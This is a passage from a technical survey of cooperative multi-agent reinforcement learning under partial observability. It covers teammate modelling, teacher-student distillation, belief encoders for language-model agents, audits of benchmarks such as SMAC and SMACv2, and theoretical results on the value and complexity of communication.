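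Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that had memory but no teammate model, and one that received the other agents' data even during execution. In all three tasks, including a partly competitive foraging game and a competitive chase, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the fully informed agent. On the colour task, a variant whose encoder was trained to reconstruct only the learner's own data performed worst of the variants tested. It had the same inputs as LIAM at execution, so the teammates' data had helped LIAM's encoder learn which parts of its history to keep.

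LIAM predicted actions less accurately in foraging and in the chase, where the other agents were often out of sight. Papoudakis and colleagues also state that if the other agents' actions do not affect what the learner observes, LIAM learns only an average over what those agents might be doing.

LIAM also tries to reconstruct everything its teammates see, whereas the theory of influence requires only what affects the agent's own part of the world. Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) address this in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, where all the agents learn at once. Their method, SMPE², gives each feature of a teammate's observation a weight between 0 and 1. Training should lower the weight of features that the agent cannot infer or that are irrelevant to its future rewards. An extra critic, which sees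 the teammates' observations only after this weighting, encourages higher weights for features that help to predict value.

SMPE² clearly outperformed a multi-agent version of LIAM on navigation and foraging tasks. Kontogiannis and colleagues give several reasons, including that LIAM has to model an exponentially growing number of joint actions. That reason is doubtful, because the outputs of LIAM's original decoder grow only linearly with the number of agents. SMPE² also rewards agents for reaching situations that give them unfamiliar beliefs, and without this bonus it failed completely in an ablation test. Its lead over LIAM may therefore come as much from exploration as from better predictions.

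### Copying a teacher that sees more

An agent can also learn from a teacher that has the global state, which is often called distillation. Hong and colleagues' imitation method for StarCraft works this way. In Chen, Mao and colleagues' *PTDE* (2022), a teacher network first learns to summarise the global state in a way suited to each agent. A student network then learns to reproduce that summary from the agent's latest observation, previous action and index, and replaces the teacher at execution. The paper reports minimal loss of performance in StarCraft, football and a document-ranking task.

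Because the student minimises squared error, its best output is the average of the summaries that fit its input. For example, if the input does not show whether a teammate is on the left or the right, and both are equally likely, the average may describe a teammate in the middle, even though the teammate is never there.

Later methods copy other parts of the teacher. *Double Distillation Network for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains local networks to match a global network's internal features and action values. In *KD-MARL* (2026), students have no critic and learn from the teacher's estimates of how much better or worse than average an action is.

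Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all know the target, because they don't know each other's random choices. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, describe three agents that must choose numbers adding up to 10. A central teacher always succeeds by picking 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whatever is still needed for the third. If each student learns its own part of this behaviour, the third doesn't know what the first has just picked, so the two choose 3 or 4 independently and the total is 10 only half the time. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) calls this the strict-product gap, after the product form of decentralised policies.

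Li and colleagues therefore keep the teacher close to what the students can do. The teacher collects data and improves its joint policy, the students copy the improved policy as well as they can, and the teacher then restarts from the students' policy. This method beat standard CTDE methods on a set of 43 tasks and matched or surpassed fully centralised ones. Their proof that the students keep improving assumes that every agent sees the full state, so it accounts for the loss of coordination but not the loss caused by hidden information.

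A teacher can also set a bad example by overestimating what its students will be able to do later. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of $0.5r$ or play the earlier game with two independent bits, which gives a reward of $r$ or $-r$. A teacher that sees the hidden bit earns $r$ by playing, so it always plays. A student that copies it has to guess and earns 0 on average. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this problem by training the teacher's values on the assumption that the local policies may choose later actions. If the local policies always chose them, the teacher would also value playing at 0 and would take the certain reward. In single-agent learning, *RAIL* (2026) goes further and lets the teacher act only on information that its student also has.

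Few studies have measured the loss directly. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026) compared a joint teacher with independently acting students in three simulated robot tasks. Two scores for the team's behaviour hardly changed in one task, fell by about 0.02 in another, and rose by 0.02 and 0.04 in the third. The differences in return were too uncertain to show whether the students did better or worse, and the test used only one trained team per task.

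### Language models with a learned belief

Language-model agents have long text histories in which a useful fact may appear once and matter several turns later. To help agents use such facts, Chen and colleagues' method, BCMAAC (belief-conditioned multi-agent actor-critic), adds a small recurrent network, the belief encoder, to each agent. At every turn, the encoder receives a structured summary of the information available to the agent, including any messages it has received, then updates its memory and produces a vector $c_{i,t}$. The language model chooses an action based on both its text history and this vector, $\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}, c_{i,t})$.

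During training, the encoder also has to predict hidden facts about the task and the type of action the agent's partner takes. After each episode, a labelling program works out the correct answers from the complete record and the environment's internal state. A centralised critic estimates the team value from both agents' vectors. The encoder learns from the critic's and actors' losses as well as from its prediction errors, whereas LIAM's encoder learns only from reconstruction. At execution, each agent keeps its language model and encoder but no longer needs the critic or the explicit predictions.

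Chen and colleagues tested pairs of agents, built on a 4-billion-parameter language model, on six tasks. In two Minecraft tasks, agents with limited vision either gathered resources with different tools or built a bridge from opposite sides of a gap. The bridge builders had to discover which pillars were safe, and the encoder learned to predict these hidden facts. In two search tasks, the agents combined evidence from English and Chinese texts, or from tables and passages. In the last two, one agent could only inspect a simulated phone or file system and the other could only change it, so the first had to pass on whatever the second needed.

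The main baseline has a centralised critic that reads the joint text history, as in CoLLM-CC. The single agent does the whole task alone. Scores are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Single agent | Central critic | Partner actions only | Hidden facts only | Both (BCMAAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
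| Search in two languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Tables and passages | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File system | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

BCMAAC had the highest average on every task, with its largest gain over the central critic on the phone task. Either kind of prediction target alone gave results between the baseline and the full method. Predicting hidden facts helped more on five tasks, while predicting the partner's actions helped more on the bridge task, where the agents had to divide the construction. Untrained agents that relied on prompts to cooperate never succeeded in Minecraft.

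Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the two-language search, BCMAAC's score of 53.2, with a standard deviation of 5.1, is little evidence of an advantage over the single agent's 51.9. The test sets are also small, with three bridge maps and 7 to 30 cases for each of the other tasks.

The ablations show that each target helps when the other is already present, but none tests the encoder with neither target. Part of the gain may also come from BCMAAC receiving its information in a structured form, such as a grid of visible pillars or a list of evidence already shared, while the baseline has to extract it from text. The agents exchange messages throughout, so the experiments test how well an agent uses what it has been told as much as what it can infer by itself.

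Chen and colleagues prove that the vectors lose nothing relevant to value if they contain everything in the agents' information that helps predict the return. This condition resembles the one on $D$ in influence-based abstraction, but training does not guarantee that a learned vector meets it. Chen and colleagues expect less benefit when a short history is enough or the agents can see nearly everything.

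### Information that is not in the history

LIAM's encoder, a distilled student and BCMAAC's belief vector are all functions of what the agent has received. Let $u$ be something hidden from agent $i$, and let $z = f(h_i)$ be whatever a predictor computes from the agent's history. If $u$ is independent of $h_i$, then

$$P(u \mid z) = P(u \mid h_i) = P(u),$$

so the best prediction is the same as before the agent had observed anything. Seeing $u$ during training can teach the agent how often each value occurs, but not which value it has now. The irreducible variance of the team value limits every such predictor.

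How well an agent can predict the rest of the system from its own history depends heavily on the environment, as the rubbish-clearing robots show. Suppose they face the same task every hour, and B still goes to the hall only when its own bin is empty. If A meets B there, A can infer that B's bin was empty that hour. If bins tend to stay as they are from one hour to the next, this helps A predict B's bin in the next hour, and an encoder trained on B's observations could learn the connection. A has to go to the hall to find out, so how much it can learn from its history depends partly on its own policy.

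If the state of B's bin is random each hour and independent of earlier hours, last hour's meeting does not help A predict whether the bin is full now. This is true however long A's memory is and however much of B's data A saw in training.

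## Whether the hidden information matters in the standard tests

Many of the methods described so far win StarCraft battles without any messages between units, even though each unit sees only part of the battlefield. In the original benchmark, SMAC, units rarely needed to know anything that only their teammates saw, so these wins don't show that agents can do without their teammates' information.

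### When hidden information is meaningful

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, call partial observability meaningful if one agent observes something that

- is relevant to what another agent should do, now or later;
- is unknown to that other agent;
- cannot be inferred from the other agent's own observations.

Information hidden from an agent matters only if it is relevant and the agent cannot infer it by itself. Another agent must also be able to observe it, because otherwise sharing could not reveal it.

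The rubbish-clearing robots can illustrate all of these cases. Suppose A's small bin is full, and A cannot see whether B's is.

| Situation | Is the state of B's bin meaningful hidden information for A? |
|---|---|
| The large bin is worth 3 points | Yes. A should stay if B's bin is full and go to the hall if it is empty. |
| The large bin is worth 1 point | No. A should stay either way. |
| The large bin is worth 3 points, and the small bins are always both full or both empty | No. A can infer the state of B's bin from its own. |
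| The large bin is worth 3 points, and neither robot can see B's bin | No. B has nothing to tell A. |

Agents can often infer hidden information only partly. In Dec-Tiger, each agent's report of the tiger's side is right 85% of the time. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) consider a two-step version in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*. If the agents listen once and their reports conflict, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening a door together is then worth −15 on average, so they should listen again, for a penalty of 2 points. If the reports agree, the agents could be 97% sure of the tiger's side, and opening the other door would be worth about 17.9 on average.

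Each agent knows only its own report. It can guess that its partner heard the same and be right 74.5% of the time, but that is not reliable enough, because opening is worth −12.2 on average if both agents act on their own reports, as in the earlier example. Their best plan is to listen twice, for a total of −4. If they could share their reports, they would open a door after agreement and listen again after a conflict, for an average total of about 10.8. The partner's report is therefore hidden information that matters, even though each agent can partly infer it.

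### Battles that a script can win

SMAC's battles always start with the same units in the same positions, and there is little randomness afterwards. If the start and the transitions are fully deterministic, some optimal joint policy is open-loop, meaning that it selects actions using only the time step and the agent's identity. Agents can then act optimally without observations, so no hidden information can be meaningful.

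Ellis and colleagues tested how well policies perform in SMAC without the normal observations. They used MAPPO and QMIX to train policies that received the time step and the agent's identity but no information about allies or enemies. The training algorithms still used the full state. They compared these policies with ones that also received the normal observations.

With MAPPO, the scripts did as well as the normal policies in several battles, including 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against an identical force. With 8 marines against 9, and 27 against 30, they did much worse than the normal policies but still won often. QMIX found good scripts for some battles where MAPPO's scripts failed. There were only four battles in which neither method learned a good script, including 5 marines against 6.

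Like Hong and colleagues' agents with a sight range of 0, the scripted agents still received the list of available actions, which reveals enemies within shooting range. Some of their success may therefore come from this list.

Ellis and colleagues also examined how much QMIX's value estimates depended on what the agents observed. They recorded thousands of battles fought by trained agents, then trained a new network to predict the original value estimates with selected features of the observations and the state set to zero. With all features hidden, the network's predictions could still depend on how far the battle had progressed, and their root-mean-square error was below 12% of the mean value in every battle tested except 5 marines against 6.

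They conclude that SMAC hardly requires agents to respond to their observations. The low errors are weaker evidence for this than the successful scripts, because an error can be small compared with the mean value but large compared with the difference between a good action and a bad one. When robot A goes to the hall, the team earns 2 or 6 points, so A's best prediction of 4 is off by 2, or 50% of the mean. If the robots also received 100 points for turning up, the same error would be 2% of the mean, but B's bin would matter just as much to A's choice.

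### Random teams and unseen enemies

SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues designed, randomises unit types and starting positions for each battle, so an agent's unit type and starting position are no longer predictable in advance. It also gives each unit type its true sight range and nearly its true attack range, instead of the same ranges for all types.

No script did well in any SMACv2 battle, even those that QMIX and MAPPO often won. Value estimates also became harder to predict from time alone. In five-against-five battles, hiding all features raised the error from 6% to 18% of the mean value for one of the game's three races, from 9% to 24% for another, and from 16% to 33% for the third. The largest increase in the original SMAC was 7 percentage points.

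These results show that agents in SMACv2 need observations, but each agent's own observations might still be enough. Units start near one another and can see further than they can shoot. An agent can do well by moving into range and attacking whatever it sees.

Ellis and colleagues added the extended partial observability challenge to make teammates' observations matter. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it as usual from then on. For each other agent, a random draw with success probability $p$ decides whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the battle. At the recommended setting of $p = 0$, only the first agent can see the enemy, even if the enemy is next to the others. The challenge also removes the list of available actions, so agents can no longer use that list to detect enemies they don't see.

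With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some battles at $p = 1$ but struggled to reach modest win rates at $p = 0$. Results at $p = 0.5$ were similar to those at $p = 0$. Hiding enemies from some agents therefore makes the task much harder. These results don't measure how much of the loss communication could recover, because none of the teams could send messages.

The gap also depended on other details of the task. When agents still had the list of available actions, seeing the enemies their teammates had spotted made little difference. The gap was smaller with five agents against five enemies, which Ellis and colleagues attribute to the agents still having more basic problems to solve. A test can therefore hide meaningful information from agents without showing whether a method handles this well.

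Phan and colleagues also changed SMAC, adding noise to the observations and more variation to the starting states. They used the new version, MessySMAC, to test AERIAL, which gives the mixing network a summary of all the agents' memories instead of the true state. AERIAL was competitive with state-based methods on the original SMAC and better than them on MessySMAC and Dec-Tiger, so a comparison on SMAC alone would not have shown most of its advantage.

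### Teams that make themselves predictable

In SMAC, a script works because the battles hardly vary. A team can also remove the need for observations by behaving predictably. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a Prediction Game. At every step, four agents each choose an action and predict the actions of the other three. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did at the previous step. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

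They trained agents with independent PPO, with and without memory. They also trained blind agents, which received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Team | Memory | No memory | Blind, recurrent network | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
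| Two agents replaced by fixed partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Blind agents scored about 90% as much as the best sighted ones. The agents had settled on regular patterns of action, which researchers call conventions, so their teammates could learn what to expect without looking. A convention is a good solution to the game because the agents earn the reward for correct predictions however they make them. A teammate's next action would normally be meaningful hidden information, but after joint training the agents already know it.

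The new partners broke the conventions, and scores fell by about half. In another experiment, two agents learned from scratch alongside two fixed partners that cycled through the actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kinds of network can therefore learn to use observations and memory when they cannot rely on a convention.

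### An audit of 37 scenarios

To find out how common such shortcuts are, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined trained policies in 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites:

- MPE, simple tasks in which agents move around a plane and sometimes send signals;
- SMAX V1 and V2, fast simulations of battles in the style of SMAC and SMACv2;
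- MaBrax, in which several agents control parts of one robot body;
- Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own;
- Overcooked V1, a cooking game in which both agents see everything, and Overcooked V2, which hides some information from them.

For each scenario, they trained agents using independent PPO and MAPPO, each with a recurrent and a memoryless policy, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. For Overcooked V1 they used only independent PPO, because a central critic would have no extra information when both agents see everything.

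The first of their six diagnostics is the difference in average return between policies with and without memory:

$$\Delta_{\text{mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{no memory}})$$

They compared runs with the same seed and required a statistically significant gain.

The other five diagnostics use mutual information, $I(X; Y)$, the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If an action and a binary signal are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the action always matches the signal, the signal provides one bit of information about the action. If they match 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits. The conditional version, $I(X; Y \mid Z)$, measures how much $X$ adds when $Z$ is already known. In the table below, $h_i$ is agent $i$'s local history, $o_i$ its latest observation, and $\bar{h}_i$ its history without that observation.

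| Diagnostic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | $I(o_i; a_i)$ | How well the latest observation predicts the agent's action |
| History–action relevance | $I(\bar{h}_i; a_i \mid o_i)$ | How much the agent's past adds to that prediction |
| Private information flow | $I(h_j; a_i \mid h_i)$ | How much teammate $j$'s history adds to the agent's own |
| Action–action coupling | $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$ | How closely simultaneous actions are linked, given both observations |
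| Directed action information | $\frac1T \sum_t I(\bar{h}_{j,t}; a_{i,t} \mid \bar{h}_{i,t})$ | How much teammate $j$'s past adds to the agent's own past, over $T$ steps |

Tessera and colleagues divided each result by the uncertainty that could be removed, to get a share between 0 and 1. For private information flow, the divisor is the uncertainty about $a_i$ that remains once $h_i$ is known. In practice, they replaced whole histories with the recurrent network's internal memory or a short window of recent steps.

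Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be positive even when two variables are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which keeps the frequency of each action but breaks its connection with observations and with other agents. They counted an information diagnostic as present only if the original estimate was higher than the mean estimate from the shuffled data. They counted memory as useful if it raised returns significantly and the recurrent policy's history–action relevance passed the same test.

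The next table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one training set-up met each criterion.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raises returns | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Simultaneous actions are linked | A teammate's past helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
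| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

MPE was the only benchmark in which every scenario met all four criteria. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often do not need to infer hidden states from history and coordinate on private information to do well on popular benchmarks.

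### How to interpret memory gains

The comparison of returns is the most direct evidence in the audit, but memory can raise returns for several reasons. Twelve of the 16 scenarios with a gain were SMAX battles. A recurrent network can use its memory just to count steps and follow a fixed sequence of actions, which a memoryless network cannot do unless it is given the time step. The gain in SMAX V1 therefore does not prove that agents had to infer hidden information.

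The lack of a gain from memory is also ambiguous. In Hanabi, as Tessera and colleagues noted in the 2025 paper, the agents' observations included the entire discard pile, so they had less to remember. In nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts, the median difference favoured the memoryless policies. An agent with memory could always ignore it, so the lower returns point to a problem in training. Better learners might have found a use for memory in the same layouts.

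### What private information flow can and cannot detect

Tessera and colleagues treat Overcooked as a check on private information flow. The designers of Overcooked V2 deliberately hid information from teammates, and the share of layouts that met the criterion rose from 20% in V1 to 82% in V2. In SMAX, the share of scenarios that met it was 67% in both versions, which they take as a sign that the redesign may not have increased the flow of private information as intended. But SMAX V2 had only three scenarios, so a different result in one would have changed its share to 33% or 100%. All three were also ordinary battles with 5, 10 or 20 units, without the extended partial observability challenge that hides enemies from teammates.

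There is a more basic difficulty with this diagnostic. In a decentralised team, each agent chooses its action based on its own history alone. Once we know that history, a teammate's history cannot improve our prediction of the action:

$$P(a_i \mid h_i, h_j) = \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(h_j; a_i \mid h_i) = 0$$

This holds for every decentralised team, even if its agents exchange messages, because any message an agent receives is part of its history. Positive estimates must therefore come from the approximations used to calculate them.

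Some results suggest that these errors are large. In a MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, memoryless policies trained with independent PPO had an estimated private information flow of 0.50 and a history–action relevance of 0.46. Both should be zero, because a memoryless policy uses only its latest observation. For the recurrent policies, the estimates were 0.01 and 0.02. In the other suites, private information flow was mostly below 0.15.

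Shuffling the actions does not correct for this kind of error. If two agents see much the same thing and the estimator only partly accounts for how one agent's observation determines its action, the other agent's observation will seem to add information. Shuffled actions are unrelated to either observation, so the baseline does not contain this error. The baseline is also easy to exceed by chance. An estimate as random as the shuffled ones would exceed their mean about half the time, and a scenario passed if the estimate did so in at least one training set-up.

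The contrast between the Overcooked versions may have a similar explanation. In V1, both agents see everything, so a teammate's observation adds nothing even if the estimator is imperfect. In V2, the agents see different things, and the diagnostic may have detected this difference without showing that either agent needed the other's information.

Private information flow also misses cases in which hidden information matters. In the earlier game with two independent bits, agent 2's bit decides whether the team earns $r$ or $-r$. Agent 1 cannot see that bit, so its action cannot depend on it, and the private information flow is zero. In practice, Hanabi did not meet the criterion, even though a player's own cards are visible to the partner and relevant to what the player should do.

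Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics describe the policies agents learned, not what the tasks require, and that other algorithms might give different results. They also acknowledge that the diagnostics measure dependence, not causation, although they describe directed action information in one of their decision rules as evidence of "genuine causal influence". If two units retreat from the same enemy and one reacts a step earlier, its past actions help predict the other's action even if neither unit influences the other.

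One of their experiments did intervene on what the agents observed, by adding noise to the observations in two MPE tasks. Returns fell more in the task with the higher observation–action relevance, as expected, but a comparison of two tasks can't establish a general relationship.

### Testing whether sharing is necessary

Success without communication on SMAC is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which hidden information matters. A team that wins by following a script has not shown that its agents can infer what their teammates see. If messages failed to improve on the script, that would not show that communication is useless.

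A more informative test is to change what agents know and measure the effect on returns, as the extended partial observability challenge does. For a communication method, the returns of agents that exchange nothing can serve as a lower reference point, and the returns of agents that observe everything as an upper one. If the two are close, no communication method can help much on that task.

Newer tests are designed so that agents have to share information. In the reasoning task of *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, two agents each receive only part of the evidence needed to answer a question, so they have to exchange clues in conversation. In the benchmark's grid-world game, each agent sees only its immediate surroundings and also has to choose which teammate to message.

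In HiddenCoop, a benchmark from *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026), two agents have to bring certain objects to their destinations. Some kinds of object need only one agent and others need both, but ordinary observation does not reveal which. At first neither agent knows, so there is nothing to share. Once one agent confirms that a kind of object needs both, it has hidden information that matters to its partner, who has to decide whether to come and help. Messages and physical actions use the same time budget, so an agent also has to consider whether telling its partner is worth the time.

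## What communication is worth in theory

Whether a message is worth the time it takes depends on how much it can improve the team's performance. A message $m$ extends the receiver's local history from $h_i$ to $(h_i, m)$. The receiver can ignore $m$, so it can still follow any policy it could follow before. If sending the message takes no time or other resources, the best value the team can achieve therefore cannot fall.

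Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove a stronger result for messages that reach everyone at once, without error and without reducing the team's reward. Sharing every observation truthfully is then at least as good as any other way of communicating, including silence and lies. This is because agents that have shared all their observations can work out which messages any other scheme would have had them send, and therefore what each agent would have known and done. They can then do the same, or something better.

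If sending messages carries a penalty, the team should weigh it against the points gained. In the earlier rubbish-clearing example, when the large bin is worth 3 points and each small bin is full half the time, the robots average 3 points without communicating and 3.25 with full information, so exchanging reports is worth 0.25. A report from B alone is worth nothing, because B still doesn't know whether A's bin is full. When B's own bin is full, staying brings 4 or 2 points with equal probability, depending on A's bin, which averages to the same 3 points as going to the hall.

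### More information can still make learning worse

These results compare the best possible policies, which a learner may not find. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) trained teams on a small grid task under two sharing rules. The agents either received each other's observations and actions one step late or shared everything immediately with no penalty for communicating. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs.

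| Steps in the task | Shared one step late | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

With immediate sharing, the best possible ten-step total must be at least 0.73, because the agents could wait a step before using anything they receive. Rewards were never negative, so the best possible total cannot fall as the task gets longer. The drop from 0.48 to 0.15 must therefore come from the learning method. Liu and colleagues conclude that communication led to higher values and more efficient learning, which fits their results on Dec-Tiger but not on the longer grid tasks.

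### A hierarchy of values

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove that the best achievable values always come in the same order:

$$V_{\text{no sharing}} \le V_{\text{one step late}} \le V_{\text{immediate}} \le V_{\text{state known}}$$

Their proof uses a model in which shared information arrives $k$ steps late. At step $t$, each agent knows the joint history up to step $t-k$ and its own history up to the present. Sharing is immediate when $k = 0$. When $k$ equals the length of the task, no shared information arrives in time to be used, so each agent has only its own history. A team with a delay of $k$ can always imitate one with a delay of $k+1$ by waiting one more step before using shared information, so a shorter delay never lowers the best value.

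The formal proof works backwards from the last step. Let $F(o, \beta)$ be the expected future reward if the joint observation is $o$ and the team follows plan $\beta$. A team that learns $o$ in time can pick a plan for each $o$, while a team that learns it too late needs one plan for all of them:

$$\sum_o P(o) \max_\beta F(o, \beta) \;\ge\; \max_\beta \sum_o P(o)\, F(o, \beta)$$

The last inequality in the hierarchy holds for the same reason, with the hidden state in place of $o$.

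Dec-Tiger shows how large the gaps can be. In Oliehoek and colleagues' version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever an agent opens one, and the task continues. If only one agent opens a door, the team gains 9 for the safe door and loses 101 for the tiger's. The other rewards are as before. Oliehoek and colleagues report a best value of 5.19 for separate agents over three steps. The other values below follow from the rules of the game.

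| What the agents can use | Best plan over three steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reports | Listen twice, then open a door if one's own two reports agree, and otherwise listen | 5.19 |
| Also their partner's reports, one step late | Listen twice, then open a door if the two first reports agree, and otherwise listen | 8.82 |
| All reports at once | Listen twice, then follow the majority of the four reports, and listen if they are tied | 13.02 |
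| The tiger's position, from the second step on | Listen once, then open the safe door twice | 38 |

Immediate sharing adds 7.8 points to this team's value, and a one-step delay removes more than half of that gain. With a two-step delay, the first reports arrive after the last decision, so the value returns to 5.19.

### Why values under free sharing are too high

A planner that assumes agents share information freely picks the best joint action for each joint history, but agents acting separately often cannot carry out those choices. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, two agents each observe 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and each then chooses X or Y.

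| Observations of agents 1 and 2 | Best actions with sharing | Value | Best actions without sharing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Y, Y | 2.0 | Y, Y | 2.0 |
| 0, 1 | X, Y | 4.0 | Y, Y | 3.6 |
| 1, 0 | X, Y | 4.4 | X, Y | 4.4 |
| 1, 1 | Y, X | 2.0 | X, Y | 1.0 |
| Average | | 3.1 | | 2.75 |

When agent 1 observes 0, it should choose Y if agent 2 also observes 0, and X otherwise. Without sharing, it has to pick one action for both cases. The value of 3.1 is correct for a team that shares its observations, but 0.35 too high for a team that doesn't.

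The overestimate comes from choosing a separate best joint action for every joint history. Using the joint history does not by itself cause it, since a centralised critic also uses the joint history and can still be accurate for the agents' current policies.

Planning with values that are too high can lead to bad decisions. In the best four-step policy for separate agents in Dec-Tiger, each agent listens three times and then opens a door only if its own three reports agree. This policy has a value of 4.80. When Oliehoek and colleagues planned step by step as if the state would be known from the next step on, the agents opened doors at the third step and then had to listen at the fourth, for a total of $5.19 - 2 = 3.19$. Planning with either of the two sharing values gave the best policy. However, a tighter bound does not guarantee a better plan. In a variant where the tiger starts on the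 left 80% of the time, the state-known value led to the best four-step policy, but the tighter immediate-sharing value did not.

The bounds are more dependable in an exhaustive search, which can discard a partial plan if even its overestimated value is lower than the value of a complete plan already found. For four-step Dec-Tiger, the search took five days with the state-known value as the bound, 99 minutes with the immediate-sharing value and 53 minutes with the one-step-delay value.

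### How hard it is to find the best policy

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with their size in the worst case. Here the problem is to decide, given a complete model, whether some policy earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps.

| Who decides | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | P-complete | An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, though probably not much faster by computing in parallel. |
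| One controller with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm exists, and exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time. |

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the result in the last row. The first two were already known. The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, even in Dec-Tiger, where each of the two agents has three actions and two possible reports. Over four steps, each agent needs an action for each of 15 possible report histories, which makes $3^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$, joint policies. A fifth step raises this to about $4 \times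 10^{29}$.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle asks whether a huge square grid can hold tiles of certain types so that all neighbours match. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if

- the squares are the same but the tiles differ;
- the squares are neighbours but the tiles don't match;
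- the first square is the corner where the grid must start, but the first agent's tile is the wrong type.

Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid. If they could tell each other their squares, they would need just two tiles that fit together, which is easy to check even if no complete tiling exists.

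Communication without a penalty removes this extra difficulty. Pynadath and Tambe show that the problem then becomes PSPACE-complete, because the team can act like one controller that receives all the observations. If the pooled observations always reveal the state, it is only P-complete. But if messages can carry a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because it includes cases where the penalty for every message exceeds any possible benefit. The best team then stays silent and faces the original problem. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied, although a particular team may still gain a lot from messages.

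### An easier case

Goldman and Zilberstein also identify an easier class of problems, in which the agents do not affect each other's states or observations. The state has a part for each agent, and the transitions are independent:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\, P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)$$

Each agent's observation likewise depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. If the two observations together determine the whole state, each agent knows its own part with certainty. To act optimally, it then needs to know only the current state of that part and the current time step. It can't learn anything more about its partner from its own history, because nothing the partner did has affected that history.

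In one example, two robots try to meet on a grid without seeing each other. With 100 squares and 20 steps, a robot's policy needs at most 2,000 entries, one for each square at each step, although there are up to $10^{40}$ possible sequences of positions. A computer can check a policy this small in polynomial time, but finding the best one may still be hard because the robots earn their reward only by meeting.

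In this class, an agent's history contains no evidence about its partner, which makes planning easier but also means that memory cannot replace communication. A robot can calculate how likely its partner is to be on each square at each time, but it can learn the partner's actual position only from a message. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that agents again need their full histories if their observations depend on each other, or if the pooled observations leave the state uncertain.

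### Communication without a channel

When agents can observe the effects of each other's actions, they can communicate without sending messages. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that an action can gather information, change the environment or signal something to a teammate. For example, two robots can agree in advance to meet at one site if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain place, and at another site if it doesn't. Robot 2 can then choose the meeting site by where it goes.

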